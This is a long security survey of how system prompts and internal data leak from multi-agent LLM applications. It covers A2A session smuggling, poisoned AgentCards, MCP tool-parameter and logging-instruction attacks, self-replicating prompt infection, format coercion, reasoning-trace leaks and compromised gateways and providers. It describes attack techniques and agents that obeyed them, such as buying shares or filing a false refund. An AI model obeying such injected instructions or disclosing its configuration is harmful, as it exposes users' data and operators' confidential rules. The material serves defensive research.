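Software usually puts the orchestrator's task where a user's message would go, so a model with instruction-hierarchy training will probably give that task at least a user's authority. A confidentiality instruction may also not cover requests from other agents. The short instruction that Zheng and colleagues tested told models not to share their configuration "with users", and a model could reasonably conclude that another agent isn't a user.

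*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested how often agents obey instructions from different sources. The six agents in the system analysed financial documents, and their system prompts told them to reject unauthorised requests. An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its role. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time through user input, 31% through messages from other agents, and 43% through tool outputs.

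The difference between sources fits the idea that agents are most guarded with users, but the researchers wrote different attacks for each source, which may explain part of it. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported only the highest rate among the three for each kind of attack. They didn't measure prompt disclosure separately.

### A supervisor that relays the request

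Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents, lets a supervisor agent divide a user's request among collaborator agents. Developers can add a router that sends simple requests straight to a collaborator. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports attacks on an energy-management application that Amazon publishes as a teaching example. The application's four agents all ran on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model.

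The supervisor's standard prompt forbids it to reveal its tools or agents. The researchers asked it to describe in general terms what help was available, and its answer was detailed enough to show what each collaborator did. They then got the supervisor to forward a request, unchanged, to the agent that advises on solar panels. That agent described its role, abilities and operating rules in its own words but did not reveal its exact prompt. The researchers reached another collaborator through the router, and it listed its tools and the inputs each one needs.

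Finally, the researchers got the solar-panel agent to open a support ticket asking for a large refund that nobody was owed. They needed only a paraphrase of the agent's prompt to do this. An online shop would worry about the same sequence, in which an attacker learns what an agent can do and then uses the agent to get money.

Unit 42 gives no success rates and doesn't measure how much of the solar-panel agent's prompt the description covered. It found no flaw in Bedrock itself and had left Bedrock's protections off. Amazon suggested turning on its guardrail against prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that this stopped every attack in the article. The demonstration is therefore mostly a warning to developers who leave the protections off, though a more persistent attacker might find requests that the guardrail misses.

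### Outside agents and the A2A protocol

One company controls all the agents in a typical Bedrock application. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard from Google, is for agents that may belong to different companies. Unit 42 describes the protocol's aim as letting agents work together "while preserving autonomy and privacy". Each agent publishes an AgentCard, which describes its skills and how to reach it. Agents then exchange tasks, messages and results without having to show each other their prompts or tools.

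A2A therefore offers the same protection as a subagent that returns free text, which can still reveal its instructions.

In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, which exploits this. A user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request to a research assistant run by the attacker. Before returning the news, the research assistant asked harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually revealing its configuration and the user's earlier conversation. An ordinary chat interface would probably have shown the user only the final news summary.

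The research assistant tried to extract the financial assistant's system instructions, among other information. Its log shows that it obtained a description of the financial assistant's capabilities, its tool schemas and the whole session history, but Unit 42 doesn't say how much of the prompt's wording this included. In a second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's consent.

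The log also records that the questions reached the financial assistant as function call results. A model that strictly followed the instruction hierarchy would not have treated those results as instructions. But a clarifying question doesn't look like an instruction, and answering it is a normal part of delegating work.

According to Unit 42, any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation carries the same risk, so A2A has no flaw that its developers could fix. Unit 42 had not seen the attack used in practice. It recommends human approval for important actions, cryptographically signed AgentCards, and a check that the remote agent's messages stay close to the original task. It didn't measure how well any of these defenses work.

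A signed AgentCard would prove that the courier company's agent belongs to the courier, but it wouldn't help if the courier were dishonest or an attacker had taken over the agent. The topic check would probably catch a question about the policy agent's configuration. It could easily miss a question about which claims need photographs, because a courier could reasonably ask it, even though the answer is the confidential rule.

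An AgentCard can itself carry an attack. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes systems that put the text of each card directly into the planning agent's input. A malicious card can include instructions to send users' data to the attacker, and the planning agent may follow them before it has exchanged any messages with the agent the card describes.

### Tools that ask for hidden context

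Tools reach an agent's input in much the same way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. When an application connects to one, it requests the tools' schemas and adds them to the model's input, so whoever runs the server writes part of the agent's hidden context.

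To use a tool, the model fills in its parameters (the information the tool needs) with whatever seems to fit, and the application sends them to the server. Suppose the courier company offers a delivery-checking tool that needs an order number and also has a field for the reason for the check. The policy agent might write that the claim is under $80 and it wants to confirm delivery before paying without photographs. The courier would then learn the rule in the agent's prompt without asking for the prompt.

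Pearcy (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, showed in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* that a server can get a model's whole system prompt through a tool parameter. Pearcy built a tool that adds two numbers and gave it an extra parameter, named after the system prompt, that the addition didn't use. When Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, called the tool, the model filled in the parameter with its prompt. Other parameter names produced the conversation history, the model's reasoning, and the inputs and outputs of tools on other servers. The tool could then send all of this to an outside address.

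The extracted text closely resembled Claude prompts that were already public, with some differences, such as a passage on the 2024 US presidential election. The resemblance is good evidence that the prompt was genuine, but it also means the leak revealed little that was new. The same tool could do more damage if connected to a company's private agent. Pearcy notes that the model didn't respond the same way every time, but gives no success rate.

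Earlier attempts put the request in the tool's description. Tenable's *MCP Prompt Injection* (2025) concluded only that "maybe" this could extract a system prompt, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported doubts about the accuracy of the returned text. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) showed a description that presented the tool as a compliance requirement and instructed the agent to send the tool every previous message.

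A parameter name may work better than a description because filling in a form is a routine task that the model is unlikely to refuse. MASLeak also uses a form to exploit this tendency.

The weakness is in the models more than in MCP. McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, also from HiddenLayer, typed the definition of a nonexistent tool into an ordinary user message and asked the model to call it. They first tried this on a banking assistant whose system prompt they had written. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models all included the system prompt in the call. GPT-4o only wrote the call out as text, where the attacker could still read the prompt, while the other three also tried to call the tool. The method also extracted the built-in system prompts of Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and o4-mini in their desktop applications, and of the programming tool Cursor.

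These models date from 2024 and 2025. Serpa and colleagues found that some of the newest models kept a random code secret in conversation, but this doesn't show how those models would fill in a tool's parameters.

Pearcy recommends that applications refuse to run tools with unused parameters. That would be difficult to enforce, because an application normally receives a tool's description but not the code on the server. An attacker could also make the tool use the parameter in some trivial way. Checking what the agent is about to send would be simpler, since a request to add two numbers should not contain a system prompt.

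### Log-To-Leak

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a malicious tool description works. The attacker runs an MCP server that the user has connected alongside a legitimate one. In one of the server's tool descriptions, the attacker tells the agent to record its work with a logging tool before it replies. The agent does the user's task as usual, then sends a copy of the interaction to the attacker.

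The description has four parts: when to make the record, which tool to use, a reason (such as an audit) and a warning not to skip the step. The researchers tested it on 555 tasks with five legitimate servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's.

| Model | Servers with valid tool calls | Share of tasks in which the agent sent a log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 63–86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 85–95% |
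| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 96–100% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 100% |

GPT-5 failed to produce valid tool calls for the other two servers, so its results there don't measure its resistance. Where its calls were valid, it was more vulnerable than GPT-4o. The four-part structure had the largest effect on GPT-4o, raising the rate on GitHub from 38% to 63%. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always obeyed a simpler request to log its work.

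Users might not notice the attack, because it changed the share of tasks completed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and server. Both exceptions involved GPT-5, which completed 72% of the GitHub tasks normally and 51% under attack. Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The log contained the user's request, the server's name, the server's response and the agent's answer. It did not contain the system prompt, so these rates don't measure prompt extraction. A model might well agree to log its answers but refuse to log its instructions. A logged answer could still reveal the refund rule.

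The researchers tested defences with GPT-4o on GitHub, where the attack succeeded 63% of the time without a defence. Sandwich prevention, which Wang and colleagues also tried against MASLeak, and IPIGuard, which plans the tool calls in advance, each lowered the rate to 60%. Having GPT-4o inspect the tool descriptions first lowered it to 55%. The detector DataSentinel missed all 100 malicious descriptions. Another detector caught 91 but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones.

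The detectors struggle because an honest tool description also includes instructions for when and how an agent should use the tool. Hu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having applications decide separately whether to allow each extra call, especially when it would send one server's data to another.

### Servers that write their own prompts

MCP also has a sampling feature, which lets a server send a request to the application's model. A server that summarises files, for example, can use that model instead of running its own. Blueinfy's *Model Context Protocol Sampling Attack* (2026) explains that the server supplies the messages and a system prompt, and can request that the application include other context. The server then receives the model's answer.

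Unit 42 built a malicious server for an unnamed programming assistant. In three published demonstrations, the server made the model write a hidden story at the user's expense, changed how it behaved in later messages and got it to create a file. None of them extracted a system prompt, although a malicious server looks like a promising way to do so.

The risk should decline as applications update. The July 28, 2026 version of MCP deprecates sampling, meaning that developers should stop using it. According to MCP's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the feature will keep working in versions released over the following year. However, MCP's Python library can't send sampling requests over connections that use the new version. Servers that need a model are supposed to call a provider directly, which gives them no access to the application's context.

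### Prompt Infection and later work

Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* how an injected prompt can spread from the agents that read a malicious tool or document to the other agents in the system. The attacker hides the prompt in an email, PDF or web page. It contains instructions for the first agent to abandon its task, do a job for the attacker and copy the whole prompt into its output, along with a space for collecting data. The next agent reads the same prompt, adds its own data and passes it on.

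Lee and Tiwari suggested that an attacker could record each agent's tools in the data space to work out how the system was built. In their experiments, the attack stole invented customer records, not prompts. One agent read the infected document, another retrieved the records and a third wrote code to send them out. MASLeak later used the same idea of copying to extract system prompts, starting from a user's query.

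The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The self-copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often when agents could read only part of the message history than when they shared all of it, because one agent that failed to copy the prompt could stop the spread. A version that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Copying was less important when agents shared the full history. For data theft in larger groups, the version that didn't copy itself did better, probably because copying gave each agent one more step to get wrong.

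An infection can persist through shared memory. In a simulated town of up to 50 agents, each agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. GPT-4o rated the infected text 1.94 out of 10 for importance, and the infection soon died out. When the text included an instruction to rate it 10, GPT-4o did so, and the infection reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns.

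Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the success rate by only 5%. Combining the label with an instruction not to let other text change the user's request reduced the rate to 3%, and combining the label with a special symbol to mark agents' text stopped every attack. But the researchers wrote the attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones might get through. The symbol alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers changed the wording.

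Paul and Nandy replaced labels with cryptographic signatures, which an attacker can't forge, and with a record of which agents contributed to each message. This reduced the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They tested a fixed set of attacks and acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

It is also unclear why signatures would help so much once an agent has been misled, because the software would still sign that agent's messages, including any instructions copied from an infected document.

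## Leaks through output formats and intermediate results

Even if the policy agent refuses every request for its prompt, a customer may still receive part of it, because the application produces a lot of intermediate data and some of that data can end up in the answer.

### How internal data becomes a reply

When a customer asks about a refund, the dispatcher chooses an agent, a safety classifier may label the message as harmless or suspicious, and an agent may look up the order with a tool or retrieve a page from the staff manual. Each step produces an object, which is data with named fields. Software usually writes objects as JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. WithSecure Labs' *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a shop chatbot that handles order summaries, refund requests and inappropriate questions in separate chains of processing. Each chain typically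 returns JSON or a similar format, and the application may pass that output to another chain.

Agents need some of these objects to do their work, so the application adds them to the model's input. The model is supposed to turn them into a sentence such as "Your refund is on its way", but it can copy an object into its reply instead. The application's code can also cause a leak, for example by sending the customer the full record of a run instead of only the last message. In both cases, checking the reply before it is sent would keep the object from reaching the customer.

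### The Quarkslab case

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 26, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a client's customer-support assistant before its release. The testers soon knew that the assistant used LangChain, an open-source framework, because its answers included a prefix that LangChain uses to identify each run.

In the first 129 of more than 200 attempts, they tried to make the assistant say something about itself. They attached such questions to ordinary requests, disguised the wording, and supplied fake debugging records and false tool results. None of this worked. Attempt 130 specified an output format instead of asking for information, and it also failed. Attempt 131 used the same approach and produced the first leak.

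Quarkslab uses the term "format coercion" for asking an assistant for raw data instead of prose. The testers used this technique to obtain the names of the dispatcher and its agents, the tools and their arguments, the safety classifier's output, and internal procedures written for support staff, though the assistant never disclosed its system prompt. They then used a short script to collect the contents of the knowledge base, one subject at a time.

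To protect the client, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a laboratory copy, an assistant for an invented health insurer. The assistant has a dispatcher, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier and four fictional procedures. In one example, it answers a question about an insurance claim in normal prose, but returns the tool's raw output when the user asks for the same answer in JSON.

The copy runs on gpt-4.1-mini because Quarkslab didn't know which model the client used. The copy is simpler than the real system, and El Yadini says it shows the mechanism, not the success rate. The 129 failures don't give a success rate either, since the testers were trying different techniques. They repeated promising requests in new sessions until the results were reliable. A model might still have invented some details of the agents' configuration, but it is less likely to have invented a whole set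 of staff procedures.

The leaked data would be useful to an attacker even without the system prompt. The classifier's output, for example, shows which messages it flags as suspicious.

### Screening the question but not the answer

Telling a model not to discuss itself guards against questions about the model. A customer who asks about a claim and wants the answer as JSON hasn't asked such a question, so the model has no reason to refuse. The answer then leaks agent names and tool fields, which a check on the output could have caught however the customer had worded the request. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix, and doesn't blame LangChain for the leak.

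Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, measured how well format requests extract system prompts. They wrote 80 prompts containing invented secrets and kept the 46 that models consistently protected against direct requests. They then asked for the same prompts in various formats, and had another model judge whether each reply disclosed any of the content, even in paraphrase. Afterwards, they had a reasoning model rewrite the prompts with stricter confidentiality rules, and repeated the test. These are the leak rates before and after rewriting for three of the formats:

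| Model | YAML (a format for settings files) | JSON | Base64 (an encoding unreadable to people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% → 63% | 24% → 4% | 9% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% → 35% | 59% → 11% | 4% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% → 4% | 37% → 7% | 4% → 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% → 54% | 67% → 57% | 9% → 4% |

Sahu and colleagues also report a rate of 98% for structured formats as a group on GPT-4.1-mini, and 67% after rewriting. They describe both figures as averages, but an average that includes 24% for JSON could hardly reach 98%. For that figure, they probably counted a prompt as leaked if any of the formats worked.

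Rewriting helped much more than a short confidentiality instruction did against JustAsk, perhaps because the new rules explicitly took priority over formatting requests. GPT-4.1-mini still disclosed most of the prompts in YAML. Its low disclosure rate in JSON doesn't conflict with Quarkslab's results, because Sahu and colleagues tried to extract the system prompt, which Quarkslab never obtained, while Quarkslab's laboratory copy leaked other kinds of data.

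### The refund service with and without a schema

Suppose the customer with the $62 headphones asks for the status of the claim as raw data. The service might reply with this object:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| handled_by | policy_agent |
| safety_check | passed |
| decision | approve |
| reason | Claim under $80, photographs not required |
| refund | 62.00 |

The customer now knows the policy agent's name and its confidential rule, without having asked about either.

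An output schema prevents this by specifying which fields a reply may have and what each may contain. The shop could allow only two fields: a decision, limited to the same three answers as in the result-only design, and an amount. Its code would copy those two fields into a new object and discard the rest. The customer would see "approve" and "62.00", or a sentence the website builds from them, such as "We have approved your refund of $62."

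Under the JSON Schema standard, an object can include unlisted fields unless the developer forbids them, so the reason could leak through an extra field. A free-text field for a friendly message would also allow the rule to leak. Building replies from templates avoids this but makes the chatbot less helpful. The shop could instead keep the writer agent and give it only the two approved fields and the customer's message, as in the result-only design.

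### How software enforces a schema

AI醬 (2026), in *「請回傳 JSON」只是請求，不是保證* (*"Please return JSON" is only a request, not a guarantee*), a post on a Taiwanese developers' site, describes two methods. With constrained decoding, available in Anthropic's API, the software turns the schema into a grammar and blocks every token that would break it. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token *t* is

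*P*′(*t*) = *P*(*t*) / Σ *P*(*u*), summed over every *u* in *A*

and every other token gets a probability of zero. Suppose that, in the decision field, a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.5, "refuse" 0.1, "ask for photographs" 0.1, and an explanation of the rule 0.3. (Each would really take several tokens.) Blocking the explanation raises "approve" to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and the other two answers to about 0.14 each.

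The second method checks the output after the model has finished. When a script runs Claude Code with a schema, the software checks the result against the schema and prompts the model to try again if they don't match. After a set number of failures, the software reports an error.

Neither method guarantees a usable answer. According to AI醬, constrained output can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit, and the capitalisation of a fixed answer may vary. Botmonster Tech's *Outlines stops your AI from ever writing broken JSON* (2026) warns that a schema controls the shape of a reply but doesn't make its values correct, and that hosted APIs offer a weaker guarantee than models a developer runs locally. In *How to Get Reliable Structured Data Out of an LLM*, Pawar (2026) reports replies that were valid JSON but had a missing field or an invented date.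 The shop's code should therefore check each reply, even if the provider promises structured output. Serpa and colleagues also recommend validating output outside the model, and advise against letting another language model be the sole judge of anything important.

A reply can also follow a strict schema and still reveal information. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) put invented personal records in system prompts and told models not to disclose anyone's data to other people. When a user asked whether someone else had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. The model had checked the record before refusing, so a refusal suggested that the person had a diagnosis.

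### Dispatch data sent to customers by accident

Internal data can also reach customers who have done nothing unusual. One developer's three-agent WhatsApp bot very occasionally sent customers a dispatch decision, in JSON that named the billing agent, instead of a reply. The software's record of one such message listed no intermediate steps and had the JSON in the final-answer field, so the model, DeepSeek V3, had probably written a tool call as ordinary text, which the software treated as the final answer.

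The developer had never seen this with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Adding detailed instructions never to output tool calls or routing data didn't fix it. A simple check for JSON in outgoing messages probably would have, since customers should never receive any.

### Streaming and error messages

Many applications stream a reply to the user as the model writes it. This makes leaks hard to block, because a user may read a confidential rule before the software can check the whole sentence. *Structured Output* (yujunwen0517, 2026) explains that LangChain can stream partial JSON or validate a complete object, but not both at once.

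Some applications also stream each agent's intermediate steps to show progress. The refund service could instead show a fixed notice such as "Checking your order" and hold the reply until it passes the check. Customers would wait a little longer for the reply to begin.

A validator can also leak information when it rejects an output. Suppose the policy agent writes "approve because under $80" in the decision field. The validator rejects this, but many validators quote the rejected value in their error message. If the website displays that message, the customer can read the rule. The shop should show customers a fixed apology and show the details only to its engineers.

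The software also shouldn't fall back on unchecked text. AI醬 notes that before version 2.1.205, Claude Code silently ignored an invalid schema and returned ordinary text, so a developer could have believed the schema was filtering replies when it wasn't. Newer versions stop with an error.

### Visible reasoning

Some products show users the model's reasoning as well as its answer, but a schema normally covers only the answer. The policy agent's reasoning could therefore reveal the $80 limit to the customer, just as it could to the next agent in a handoff.

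*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., EMNLP 2025) tested eight open-weight reasoning models with invented user profiles and instructions to replace private details with placeholders while reasoning. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces still contained at least one real detail, and no model used placeholders in more than 5.4% of its traces. In a sample of 100 leaking traces, about three-quarters of the leaks occurred when the model simply recalled the detail.

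The researchers also made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175. Their answers became more private by about 10 percentage points, but private details appeared in the reasoning about 12 points more often. Hiding the reasoning from users wouldn't have prevented every leak, because the models continued reasoning in their answers 5.55% of the time on average, and one did so 26.4% of the time.

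Green and colleagues studied users' data. Otroshi Shahreza's experiment is closer to prompt leakage because the confidential records were in the system prompt. It also included newer models, such as Gemma 4. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies leaked protected data only in the reasoning. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked data from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked data in the answer, the reasoning or both. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any model. A business rule might appear in the reasoning even more often than a personal record, since the agent has to apply it.

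Two other studies suggest how many leaks a developer would miss by checking only answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), 20.8% of 629 leaking runs leaked only in the reasoning. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined 4,000 results from agents that could infer something sensitive by combining information from several tools. The sensitive conclusion appeared only in the reasoning in 440 results, about 12% of those that leaked.

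Any check should therefore cover the reasoning too, if the application shows it to users or passes it to other agents. Deleting old reasoning from the conversation also helps. When Otroshi Shahreza removed another person's record from the input but left the earlier reasoning in place, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. Most of the other models almost never did.

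When Green and colleagues replaced private details in a model's reasoning with placeholders before it answered, the privacy of its answers improved by about 3 points on average, but their usefulness fell by about 8.

Training may work better. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained six small models to follow instructions about the format and style of their reasoning, without using any privacy examples. The share of results without a leak rose by about 22 percentage points on average in each of two privacy tests. The largest gain, 52 points, came in a test that put a secret and its password in the system prompt. Some models became less useful. The study also counted only exact matches as leaks, so it would have missed a paraphrased rule.

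Large providers now hide their models' full reasoning, but Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Some of this reasoning contained passwords and API keys.

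## Leaks through logs, gateways, prompt stores and caches

Most of the leaks described so far happen when a model writes confidential text or passes it to other software. But a system prompt is also stored as ordinary text on several computers, and anyone with access to one of them can read it.

Suppose an engineer at the online shop writes the rule about claims under $80 into the policy agent's prompt. The engineer saves the prompt in the shop's code repository and copies it to a prompt store, a database that lets staff edit prompts without releasing new software. When a customer makes a claim, the application fetches the prompt, sends it in a request through a gateway to the company that runs the model, and then saves the request in a trace store.

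| Place | Who can read the prompt in plain text |
|---|---|
| Code repository | Developers, their automated tools and anyone who gets a copy of the code |
| Prompt store | Staff who edit prompts, database administrators and anyone with the database password |
| Application | Administrators of the server and any software with access to the application's memory |
| Gateway | The gateway's operator and any other company it forwards requests to |
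| Model provider | The provider and any company whose servers it uses |
| Trace store | Engineers, contractors and the company that hosts the traces |

The shop probably encrypts its connections, but this protects the prompt only while it travels between computers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the application's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which therefore handles the request in plain text.

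### Repositories, prompt stores and installed programs

A repository keeps old versions of its files, so the $80 rule stays in the history after an engineer deletes it from the current prompt. If a company puts the prompt in software that customers install, any customer can unpack the program and look for it. Zheng and colleagues compared the extracted prompt of a Claude Code subagent with text that people had obtained this way. The refund service runs on the shop's own servers, so customers don't get a copy of its prompts, but they would if the shop released a phone app that assembled the prompts itself.

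A prompt store can hold every agent's prompts in one place, which makes it convenient for an intruder. An intruder who can also edit the store doesn't need to keep the rule secret or exploit it carefully, because changing the rule's $80 figure to $8,000 would be more profitable.

NEAR AI, a company that hosts models and agents, disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs models on its servers. From one server, the intruder got into other systems and retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older deployment. An agent's settings usually include its instructions, so the intruder probably got system prompts too.

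### A LangChain flaw that exposed credentials

The application also holds the credentials for the prompt store, the model provider and the trace store. Developers often keep these credentials in environment variables, values the operating system gives a program when it starts. A flaw in LangChain's core library, CVE-2025-68664, could expose those variables.

LangChain often serialises its objects, turning them into text it can save or transmit. It marks each object with a field named "lc", and when it loads the text again, it uses that field to identify what to rebuild as an object instead of treating as ordinary data. But LangChain failed to alter ordinary data that contained the same field, so an attacker could add the field to data that the application would save, and LangChain would later treat that data as one of its own objects.

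When LangChain rebuilt a type of object that stands for a secret, it by default replaced the object with the value of an environment variable that the attacker had named. The attacker could supply the data for this object directly or use a prompt injection to get a model to include it in its response. The attacker still needed some way to see the rebuilt data to learn the value.

LangChain fixed the flaw in December 2025. The new versions escape the field so that the library can distinguish ordinary data from its own objects, and they no longer read environment variables by default. An attacker who used the flaw to steal a password for the prompt store could have read the system prompts there, though the flaw didn't reveal them directly.

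### Gateways that read or change requests

Developers use gateways to manage keys, reduce costs, switch to another model when one fails and reach many models through a single interface, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). A gateway's operator can read every system prompt that passes through it and can also change the replies.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often operators abuse this position. They bought access to 28 gateways on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected another 400 free ones from public communities. They then sent requests containing secrets that they controlled, such as keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), and watched for anyone using them. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about the study, breaks down the results:

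| Behaviour | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code in replies | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted key | 0 | 1 |

About 4% of the free gateways used a planted AWS key. More may have recorded the keys, because an operator who saves a request but never uses the secret leaves no sign. The same applies to system prompts, so an operator could read the refund rule and sell it to fraudsters without triggering an alert.

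The figures come from the cheap end of the market. Most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the researchers excluded gateways built for large companies. A shop that buys from an established vendor probably faces a lower risk. It could also run an open-source gateway such as LiteLLM on its own servers, which would keep its prompts from an outside gateway operator but not from the model provider.

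An honest operator can also expose its customers if it relies on access from someone less honest. In one test, the researchers leaked an OpenAI key, which people used to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. In another, they set up poorly secured decoys, which handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex. The users of those sessions may not have known that their requests passed through a decoy.

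*Your Agent Is Mine* evaluates three defences that a developer can run without the gateway's help: blocking tool calls that break a policy, screening replies for anything unusual and keeping a log that nobody can alter undetected. These defences can limit or document the damage when a gateway changes a reply, but they can't stop it from reading a request.

AEGIS, the system proposed in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, deals with that problem by processing requests inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that its operator can't look into. The application first checks cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked all four types of attack from *Your Agent Is Mine* and added little delay. The model provider still receives the prompt in plain text.

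The protection an enclave provides also depends on the software inside it. During the NEAR AI breach, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. This was probably because the flaw was in the program that has to read the requests.

### Two million planted secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that covered gateways and the providers behind them. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that appeared nowhere else.

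The secrets included web links and AWS keys, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. The keys worked, but they belonged to empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. When someone tried a key, the researchers could look up the prompt that had contained it and the model, gateway and privacy setting they had chosen for that prompt.

The team also mapped the routes requests took. Each request included the URL of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Some requests contained deliberate mistakes, and each gateway along the route added a layer to the resulting error message. These layers showed which systems the request had passed through. The team traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

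A gateway's privacy policy may not identify every company that receives a customer's prompts. One operator did not disclose that its gateway was forwarding some traffic to an inference marketplace, where independent sellers offer access to models. The operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

### Break-ins at three providers

Attackers had broken into three companies that host models, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers stole every request that the researchers sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The attackers tested some of the keys within hours, searched the AWS accounts for other credentials and tried to add their own users.

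Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, they would also have got the system prompt in each request, and nothing the model did could have prevented it.

The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The experiment doesn't show how many system prompts the attackers took or whether they wanted any. They were clearly interested in AWS keys, which are easy to find automatically and use for profit. A refund rule in a system prompt is worth less to most thieves, but someone with a large collection of stolen requests can search it for such rules later.

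### Resellers and a laboratory that opened the links

The marketplace sends requests to the seller with the lowest price, so sellers could read prompts without breaking in. Some had turned on logging and kept the prompts they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand while trying to log in remotely to a server as its administrator.

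Dragos also found that systems at an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the laboratory's models between July and October. The same thing happened when the researchers reached those models through American hosting companies.

KBY Technologies describes one case that is harder to attribute to an automated security scanner, which might open links without any person reading the prompts. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent a prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the rest.

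MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, published a notice on November 24 in response to OpenRouter's report on the incidents. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises MiniMax's explanation that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax turned the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties. It is unclear whether Dragos's laboratory is MiniMax.

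### How far a privacy setting reaches

Many of these requests carried a setting called Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. The Chinese laboratory's systems opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests the researchers had marked as ZDR or "no data collection", a higher share than for its prompts overall. Two of the three break-ins also exposed ZDR requests, and Moore said that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

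Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise by the company that receives the request. It doesn't necessarily bind other companies further along the route, even though each of them can see the whole prompt and response. It also doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive, because it only covers what the company keeps.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the gateway removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Some of these were precautionary. OpenRouter also notified customers who might have been affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has named the providers concerned, so the three that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that attackers broke into. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers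 and is checking for undisclosed forwarding.

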